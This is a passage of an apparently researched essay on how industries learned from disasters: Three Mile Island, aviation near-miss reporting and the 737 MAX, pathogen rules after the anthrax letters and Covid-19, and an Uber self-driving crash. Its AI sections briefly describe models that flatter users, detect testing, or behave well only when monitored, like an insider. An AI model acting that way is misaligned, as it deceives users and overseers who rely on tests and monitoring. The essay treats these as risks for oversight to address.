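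Some of the gains may not have lasted. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that pressure from Congress weakened the safety culture in the 1990s, and the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse fits that argument. However, the NRC counted far fewer significant events in 2007 than in 1985.

Counting outages can also miss a serious danger. Unit 1, the other reactor at Three Mile Island, had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted. Yet before the accident, Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned outages of all 47 plants.

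### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities ordered no new reactors in the years after the accident, but orders were already rare by 1978, when they placed the last one before it. Koomey and Hultman (2011) found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

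Utilities had planned for more demand than came. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks, which lengthened its doubling time from ten years to 23. Utilities usually aim to have 15–20% more generating capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates peaked at around 20% just after the accident, and a company building a reactor had to borrow for years before it could sell any power. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent producers. Utilities had raised their own costs, too, by starting construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

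The accident added to these problems. New safety rules forced expensive and slow changes to half-built plants, and people stopped trusting an industry that had assured them such an accident couldn't happen. Koomey and Hultman think some of the new rules were justified, so part of the extra cost was necessary to run reactors safely. They doubt anyone will ever know exactly how much of the decline Three Mile Island caused. France, Germany and the UK also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident.

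The accident's share of the blame for delays and costs varied from plant to plant. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985* gives the cost of New York's Shoreham plant as $4.2 billion over 12 years, and California's Diablo Canyon as $5.6 billion over 17 years. Shoreham never went into commercial operation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and the local county refused to take part in one for Shoreham. One setback at Diablo Canyon was unrelated to the accident. Builders had reversed pipes in a way that virtually disabled the plant's earthquake protection. The clearest case of delay caused by the accident is Three Mile Island's own Unit 1. It was undamaged but, according to *Physics Today*, did not restart until 1985.

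Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame the accident for much more, arguing that it halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Even if that number is right, it measures the harm from not building reactors, and the accident is responsible for only part of that, since most of the orders would probably have dried up anyway. The accident made it slower and more expensive to finish the plants under construction, and probably made it harder to start building again once demand and interest rates recovered.

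After Three Mile Island, the NRC did not license another new reactor for construction until 2012. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee opened in 2016, 43 years after work on it began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 set the industry back further, as did cheap natural gas in later years.

### How far the comparison fits AI

After Three Mile Island, existing reactors became safer, but the designs that might have replaced them were not built. AI development is nearly the opposite, because developers replace their models within months and keep releasing stronger ones whether or not anyone has learned to run the old ones safely.

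That makes the timing of the nuclear reforms discouraging. Most of the fall in outages came more than six years after the accident. A utility could wait that long because it expected to run the same reactor for decades. If an AI developer took six years to fix a model, nobody would still be using it. Changes to the organisations, such as permanent inspectors and shared fault reports, would be more likely to stay useful.

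AI developers also have weaker reasons to create a body like INPO. Utilities joined partly because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which concluded that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". That could be true of AI too, but AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers also don't generally need an insurer's approval to release a model.

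Safety improvements at nuclear plants also paid for themselves, which may not happen with AI. David and colleagues calculate that the 27 plants with clear improvements saved about $48 million a year on replacement power. Some AI failures cost developers money, but a chatbot that flatters its users may be profitable. Unit 1 also had an excellent record despite a dangerous flaw, and this could happen even more easily with a model that recognises when it is being tested.

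The halt in orders was a loss for electricity companies, but a similar halt in AI would give alignment researchers more time. It would also delay any new design that was easier to make safe. We can't tell from the nuclear case which effect would be larger, because the nuclear halt came mostly from weak demand for electricity, and there is no sign of weak demand for AI.

New reactor companies may be a better comparison for AI developers, since many are start-ups that have never built a reactor and want to move quickly. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The programme aimed to have reactors sustaining fission by July 4, 2026. INPO was talking to many other developers, and several companies said they might join, although one called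 it "too early" to commit fully. The NRC was planning fewer inspections at power plants, and its chair justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which the older companies had spent more than 40 years building.

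## Near-miss reporting in aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation began collecting near-miss reports in 1976, three years before American nuclear utilities began sharing reports of their faults after Three Mile Island. Reporting began after a crash that resembled an earlier near miss at another airline. Pilots and others have since filed more than two million reports, but these did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old aircraft, in 2018 and 2019.

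### A near miss that one airline knew about

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a Virginia mountain in cloud while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. All 92 people aboard died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach without giving them an altitude to keep. The captain called 1,800 feet "the bottom", and the first officer immediately began descending to it, but that altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. The captain then noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for an earlier stretch, but decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the first warning of the ground came seven seconds before impact.

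Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) describes how the pilots reported the mistake to United through a new scheme that allowed anonymous reports. United asked several other pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend changes, though it sent its own crews a reminder.

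United also spoke to staff at the Dulles tower. The tower belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. United's representative understood that controllers would in future clear aircraft for this approach about 30 miles out. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the TWA crew had descended to 1,800 feet while still about 40 miles away.

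The misunderstanding was years old by then. The Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that the situation could be disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it six months later. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA also had no formal system for reporting dangerous procedures.

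### Why people report to NASA

The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. Few pilots wanted to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. The airline pilots' union said another body would have to receive the reports and suggested NASA, which already studied human error in flying and had no power over pilots.

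NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, records 1,464 reports in three months. The same pilots had ignored a similar offer from the FAA a year earlier, so their response to NASA is unusually good evidence that it matters who receives a report. The change of recipient may not explain all of the difference, since FAA leaders also pushed for strong protection from penalties.

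Reynard, a lawyer who directed NASA's reporting system from 1980 to 1996, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* how it earned people's trust. On the paper form, reporters write their names on a strip, which NASA date-stamps, removes and mails back to them. The strip gives them proof of filing, and the reports NASA keeps don't have their names on them. Analysts also delete the names of airlines and other people.

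People who file reports get two kinds of legal protection. First, the FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or licence suspension for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was accidental and the person had no others in the past five years. Reynard thinks a reporting system could survive without the second protection but not without the first. Neither covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. Reynard believes this saved it, because a more generous waiver would have interfered with enforcement and eventually been abolished.

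Reporting is voluntary because people who have to file a report may write as little as possible. NASA wants to know why someone made a mistake, and only that person can explain what they were thinking. NASA also sends each reporter a letter and a copy of its newsletter, since people stop reporting if nothing seems to come of their reports. Some people report for reasons other than self-interest. About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so those reporters had no penalty to escape.

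According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), by April 2026 the system had received 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations able to fix a problem, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. AOPA credits the reports with helping to change the wording that contributed to the TWA crash, so that controllers now give an altitude to maintain along with the clearance. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

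Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents its reporting system has prevented.

### Investigating causes without assigning blame

After a crash, the NTSB investigates, publishes what it finds and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone, prosecute anyone or change a regulation, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The international rules on accident investigation similarly make prevention the only purpose and exclude assigning blame.

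This separation helps because people who might lose a lawsuit have good reason not to admit a mistake. It also changes what investigators look for. A court considering TWA 514 might have needed to know only whether the captain broke a rule, but the NTSB had to explain why a qualified crew with the chart in front of them thought they could descend. The cockpit recorder had preserved their conversation. Investigators traced the error to a poorly drawn chart and to phrases that pilots and controllers understood differently, and dismissing a careless pilot would not have fixed either problem for other crews.

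The NTSB's independence from the FAA mattered too, because the FAA had ignored earlier warnings. If the FAA had run the inquiry, it might have been less willing to publish the letter TWA sent in 1970.

Fatal accidents have since become much rarer. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation calls the decline dramatic and names terrain warning systems as one of the main reasons. Those systems are designed to prevent the kind of accident that killed the people on TWA 514. Investigation and reporting help identify which equipment and procedures need to change, but the decline doesn't show how much this work contributed.

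### Fifteen predicted crashes

In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Investigators soon suspected the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so if that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots worked out how to stop it.

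Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. On December 3, its engineers estimated the risk of letting the aircraft fly on. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* sets out their assumptions:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime of 30 years.
- When MCAS activated by mistake, 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly.
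- A crash would kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground.
- Boeing would have a fix by July 2019.

They predicted that, without a fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the next few months. In March 2019, the same software caused Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 to crash six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

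The FAA predicted 15 crashes but did not ground the aircraft. It expected to have a fix within months, and the prediction covered decades of flying by a fleet more than ten times as large as the one then in service. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate only 233. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 40, or about 1 in 20 if the fleet averaged half its eventual size over its lifetime.

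The answer depends heavily on how many crews would fail to respond. Other things being equal, the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that number.

| Crews that fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Expected crashes, December 2018 to July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. At a U.S. House hearing in December 2019, committee chair Peter DeFazio pointed out that crews had already faced the fault twice when the FAA did the calculation. One crew in Indonesia had recovered, and the crew of Lion Air 610 had not. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash in the first two cases was about 1 in 50. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since the FAA did the calculation only because one of them had ended in a crash.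 Crews might also do better after reading the directive, but the evidence gave little support for so much confidence in pilots.

Boeing had evidence to the contrary from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that he had not known about this test or the details of his agency's risk calculation. In February 2019 he had briefed DeFazio on the Lion Air crash, which the FAA was then describing as a "one-off".

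Boeing had also discouraged airlines from giving their pilots simulator training for the MAX, because the aircraft would have been harder to sell if pilots needed it. In June 2017, its chief technical pilot for the 737 complained to a colleague that Lion Air might want such training and said he was trying to find a way to avoid it. In January 2020, after both crashes, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

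### Why the calculation did not ground the fleet

Good Morning America reported that the FAA's assessment was meant to set a deadline for fixing the MAX. The agency's engineers weren't calculating whether to ground it. Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after the crashes, acknowledged that the risk was unacceptable, but the agency had believed its directive to pilots was enough in the meantime. According to the House committee, however, the prediction of 15 crashes already took the directive into account. If so, the directive was no reason to worry less about the prediction.

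Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In a later written answer, he said the agency did know that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS and had already decided that Boeing must change the design. The FAA therefore knew enough to order a repair, although the full investigation took a year.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes a more general weakness in the method. The FAA compared a single best estimate with its safety limits, without fully accounting for how wrong the estimate might be. Staff sometimes tested the effect of changing one assumption, but not several at once. They decided how urgently to act based on the risk to the fleet over 90 days and the time before the total risk reached a set limit. The FAA also had no documented process for independent experts to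 check the result. The Columbian reported that the agency declined to discuss the 2018 calculation with the reviewers.

As at NASA before the Challenger disaster, following the rules wasn't enough. In early 2019 the FAA reviewed how Boeing had developed MCAS and found no violations. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for approving the aircraft. According to HSToday's coverage of the findings, gaps in this process had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Some of the FAA's key engineers did not know that Boeing had revised the software. ASRS could hardly have made up for this, because pilots can't report a hazard they don't know about until they encounter it in flight.

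### Whether the lesson lasted

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The act aimed to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight of new aircraft approvals, added safety reporting requirements and ordered the National Academies review. It also legally protected employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers who report safety problems. Some whistleblowers have since told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still short of staff, and warned of undue pressure under the arrangement that lets a manufacturer's own employees do some of the FAA's approval work.

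In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. No one was seriously injured. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and later refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. After the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the agency had waited several days for more data before grounding the MAX, even though it was the plane's second crash in five months.

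The decision was easier in 2024, because the aircraft had a hole in its side and mechanics could inspect the others for the same fault. But the FAA still seems to have become more willing to act before investigating.

The FAA had made less progress on preventing such faults. The crashes had drawn attention to how it approved designs, but Boeing's improper installation of the panel was a manufacturing failure. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* found those processes ineffective. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The response to the crashes had left weaknesses in production oversight, much as the US prepared for terrorism after 2001 and neglected natural disasters.

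The FAA has again had to decide what to do while a manufacturer works on a fix. In 2023, a device designed to protect the MAX's engines after bird strikes sent smoke into the cabin of one aircraft and the cockpit of another. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that one FAA team wanted every airline to change its takeoff procedure until the fix was ready, while another objected that this could overload pilots and create new dangers. Either team could have been right. The inspector general opened an investigation into how the FAA had handled the dispute.

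### The conditions that made learning work

Near-miss reporting works well in aviation partly because so many flights are alike. Crews fly the same approaches in the same types of aircraft for decades, so a warning from one crew is useful to thousands of others. MCAS was new, so the FAA had to guess how pilots would cope with it. AI developers are in that position every few months, when they release a new model. But millions of people may use a model within days, which gives developers many near misses to learn from if someone collects them.

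Investigators also need evidence that survives the accident. Aircraft carry recorders built for this purpose, and after a near miss the pilots can explain what they were thinking. AI developers can keep detailed logs, but outsiders depend on the company to share them. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is less reliable than a pilot's, especially if the model can detect when someone is testing it. The developer's employees may be better witnesses, and they need the same assurance that they won't lose their jobs for reporting.

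In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes, the NTSB investigates the causes of accidents, and the FAA enforces the rules. Pilots report to NASA because it can't punish them, and the NTSB can criticise the FAA because it is independent of the FAA. An AI company that investigates its own accident has to do all three jobs while protecting itself from lawsuits, which is one reason people have called for independent investigation of AI incidents.

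Someone must also have the power to stop the flights. The FAA had that power throughout but didn't use it on the MAX until after a second crash. Even without a precise estimate of how pilots would respond, it could have calculated that if 1 crew in 10 failed, there was about a 1-in-5 chance of another crash before July.

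## Pathogen research after the 2001 anthrax letters and Covid-19

American officials treated the 737 MAX crashes as a problem of aircraft regulation, but after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, they treated dangerous germs as a threat to national security. They responded to the letters with criminal penalties, background checks and a lot of money. The anthrax letters are therefore a good test of whether treating a danger as a security threat leaves a country better able to deal with it. Covid-19 is a test of whether a disaster can lead to better rules when people disagree about what caused it.

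### How the US responded to the letters

The anthrax letters went to Capitol Hill and to journalists in New York and Florida, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax between October 4 and November 20, 2001, and that five of them died. Public health officials began the investigation, but the FBI soon took over.

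The US already had some rules because of an earlier near miss. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post, which no law prevented (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The supplier became suspicious when the man rang to complain about the wait, and police recovered the vials unopened. Congress then ordered the health department to list especially dangerous germs and toxins, now known as select agents. From 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving these agents, but not if they only kept them. So when the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories had anthrax bacteria, the government's list was probably incomplete.

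Congress closed this gap quickly. The USA PATRIOT Act became law on October 26, 2001, while people were still falling ill. It made possessing such germs without a peaceful purpose punishable by up to ten years in prison, and it barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from handling select agents. A second law, in June 2002, required every laboratory that held select agents to register and put its staff through security checks. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the new rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the first year. Early prosecutions frightened scientists. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student who faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed.

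The government also spent much more on biodefence research, and some of the money went into high-containment laboratories, which are built to stop dangerous germs from escaping. We can't tell how much of the increase was due to the letters, because they arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks and Congress was responding to both.

### More people with access

In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a US Army medical researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the scientists the government employed to defend the country against such attacks. The government had responded to the attacks by hiring more scientists for this work.

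The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) records concerns that the new laboratories raised the risk of accidents and gave more targets to anyone who meant harm, including their own staff. By the end of 2012, according to Morse, over 400 sites and more than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents. There are no reliable figures for 2001, since laboratories did not yet have to register just to keep these agents. In *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, the Congressional Research Service considered a register of all high-containment laboratories, but expected it to help more with planning than with security.

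Giving twice as many people access to dangerous pathogens doesn't increase the total risk if screening halves the chance that any one of them will misuse the pathogens. But the checks introduced after the anthrax letters screened mainly for things such as criminal records, illegal drug use and links to terrorism. They could keep out some dangerous strangers, but were much less likely to catch a trusted scientist with a clean record.

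Congress had changed the law within weeks of the first letters, but the government took 11 years to address the risk from insiders, which its own investigators thought was the cause. In July 2010 the president ordered stricter security for the most dangerous select agents, and a federal panel chose 13 of them. Laboratories that hold these agents must now assess staff before and after giving them access, and teach them to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Morse notes that the FBI's conclusion about the source of the spores played an important role in the design of these rules. Federal guidance on them is dated October 2012.

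Some doubt remains about that cause. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council panel agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not show where the spores came from. The panel's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on ordinary detective work. The case against Ivins never went to trial. The worry about insiders would still apply if the FBI had the wrong scientist, but it would be weaker if the spores did not come from an American laboratory.

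The rules did give the government much better records. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases of select agents. None involved a theft, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. Most of the reports concerned releases, so a system built for security also collected information about safety. Morse cautions that it is still hard to show whether the rules stopped anyone from obtaining a dangerous pathogen.

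### What happened to the research

Some prominent scientists announced that they would give up work on select agents rather than comply with the new laws. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez et al., 2010) examined whether the laws had damaged the field. It compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control.

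After 2002, scientists published more papers a year on both select agents, Ebola and anthrax. More new authors joined the field, and more institutions worked together. American researchers wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but foreign collaboration declined in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than before, while those in the control field did not.

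The largest effect was on cost. The numbers of papers below are from Morse's account of the study, and the costs follow from them.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
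| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. But research on the control also became more expensive, which suggests costs were rising anyway. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

The security rules may be responsible for only part of that. The rules and the biodefence money arrived at about the same time, and a surge of money would probably reduce papers per dollar even without new rules, because laboratories have to build and hire before they can publish. The control can't correct for this, because *Klebsiella* was not a target of the biodefence money. Morse adds that the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the growing share of salaries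 that universities expected grants to cover.

Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules hindered their work. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of those working on select agents said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting collaboration. Berger (2018), in *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, looked for less visible effects, such as abandoned projects and lost opportunities to train people. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

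Rules of this kind are easier to add than to remove. *Trimming tiers* (2025) reports that the government has changed its list of the most dangerous select agents only twice, adding an agent each time, and has published no criteria for removing one.

### What the money bought

*Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* finds that research on anthrax vaccines increased significantly after 2000, led by the US, and suggests the letters as a possible reason. The increase suggests that more people know how to work on these vaccines, though not necessarily that the vaccines are better. The investigation also helped develop microbial forensics, a way of tracing germs to their source. The Justice Department credits this method with a critical lead in the case and expects to be better prepared for another attack. The new scientists whom Dias and colleagues counted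 are another benefit, though many did not stay in the field.

According to Morse, Germany took a different approach, treating bioterrorism mainly as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. It passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on rules for handling germs safely, some of which dated back to 1900. But Germany had only anthrax hoaxes that year, so its experience can't show how well this approach would have worked after a real attack.

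The American response brought in money and people, as supporters of securitization would hope, while research and most foreign collaboration continued despite what critics might have feared. Its main weakness was that it focused on keeping pathogens away from outsiders, even though the investigation pointed to an insider.

### Rules on risky experiments

The select agent rules mostly govern who may hold a listed germ, and much less what they may do with it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright's complaint that only two categories of experiment required special review. Much of the concern is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They hope to learn how it might evolve and to design vaccines in advance, but an altered germ could escape.

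The government began to regulate these experiments before Covid-19. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a dispute over two influenza papers exposed weaknesses in how federal agencies reviewed such work, and new policies followed. The government paused funding for some of the experiments in 2014. In December 2017, after six years of debate, the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund them. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. Nobody had died, so rules can be tightened without a disaster, though in this case it took years.

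Covid-19 led to some new limits on risky virus research, which makes it a weaker example of the wasted warning Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the government's biosecurity advisers began discussing reforms in January 2020, but put them on hold to work on the pandemic. The pandemic later strengthened the case for reform, because Covid-19 was a catastrophe even though it killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. Critics of risky research therefore argued that the rules should cover more than the deadliest viruses.

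In May 2024 the White House announced rules requiring special review for more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. The rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, but the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for stricter rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the final version deserved an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky experiments.

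The new rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ended some foreign projects and suspended others while it waited for the new policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

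The 120 days passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order.

This policy is stricter than the one it replaced. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A single independent board must review borderline proposals. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The board was due 90 days after the policy, in October 2026. Guidance for laboratories was due in November, though another passage in the same document allows until January 2027. Suspended research has to wait for both. The policy doesn't ban privately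 funded research, and banning it would require further action.

Covid-19 therefore did lead to new rules on pathogen research, but they took more than four years to produce, and the government ordered their replacement the day before they were due to take effect. A law would be harder for the next president to undo. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the full U.S. Senate in September 2025, would set up a permanent Life Sciences Research Security Board.

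It is also unclear how well the 2026 policy will work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, promises a single clear standard that will restore public trust. But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in doing the research safely and not risk banning work that helps to detect and treat disease.

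### Disagreement over where the virus came from

People disagree about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory or spread to people from animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the debate over research rules intensified as politicians raised questions about the virus's origin. Some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others feared that strict rules would stifle valuable work without making anyone safer.

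The two explanations can lead to opposite policies. If the virus came from wildlife, it makes sense to look for other dangerous viruses in animals before they infect people. If it came from a laboratory, collecting such viruses and bringing them back for study could start the next pandemic. In October 2026, SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* reported that NIH was restarting a research network on emerging diseases but had banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

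Nobody has produced evidence of how the pandemic started that is as decisive as the cockpit recording from TWA 514. The US government also had a stake in the answer because it had funded virus research in Wuhan. People who suspected a laboratory leak had reason to doubt officials who defended that research, and scientists who did such work had reason to fear that new rules were punishing them for something they hadn't done.

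Some reforms make sense whether or not a laboratory accident in Wuhan started the pandemic, because laboratories have accidents anyway. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's safety rules from research with engineered genetic material to all research with biohazards. The draft also includes a standard form for reporting accidents. Such rules are unlikely to satisfy people who want the riskiest experiments to stop.

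### Where a security response could go wrong with AI

Background checks and locked doors can stop someone from stealing an AI model, just as they can keep a stranger away from anthrax. They do much less to prevent harm from a misaligned model that a developer is already using in its own systems. Such a model is more like an insider, because it has legitimate access and may behave well whenever its inputs suggest it is being monitored. A government that responded to an AI accident mainly by tightening security could spend heavily and do almost nothing about this problem.

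Broad bans could also stop useful safety research. Provoking a model to misbehave in a contained setting resembles gain-of-function research in purpose and risks. A rule against making AI systems more dangerous might halt these experiments along with reckless ones, much as the 2025 order led to a pause in tuberculosis research.

A list of forbidden systems would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date. The 2026 pathogen policy deliberately moved from lists to a judgement about consequences, which can cover new dangers but leaves researchers less certain about what the rules allow. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by having reviewers and written guidance ready before a ban begins.

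## Self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents

Driving software has been through more accidents, investigations and new rules than any other kind of AI. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the US government began requiring crash reports in 2021, and California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after the company gave regulators an incomplete account of an accident. Driving is a much narrower task than the ones people give chatbots, and crashes are hard to miss, so if people can learn from any AI accidents, they should be able to learn from these.

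### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash.

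The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

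The software detected that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, to guard against false alarms. After that second the car could no longer avoid her, and the design did not allow full braking just to lessen the impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its own system on. The simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

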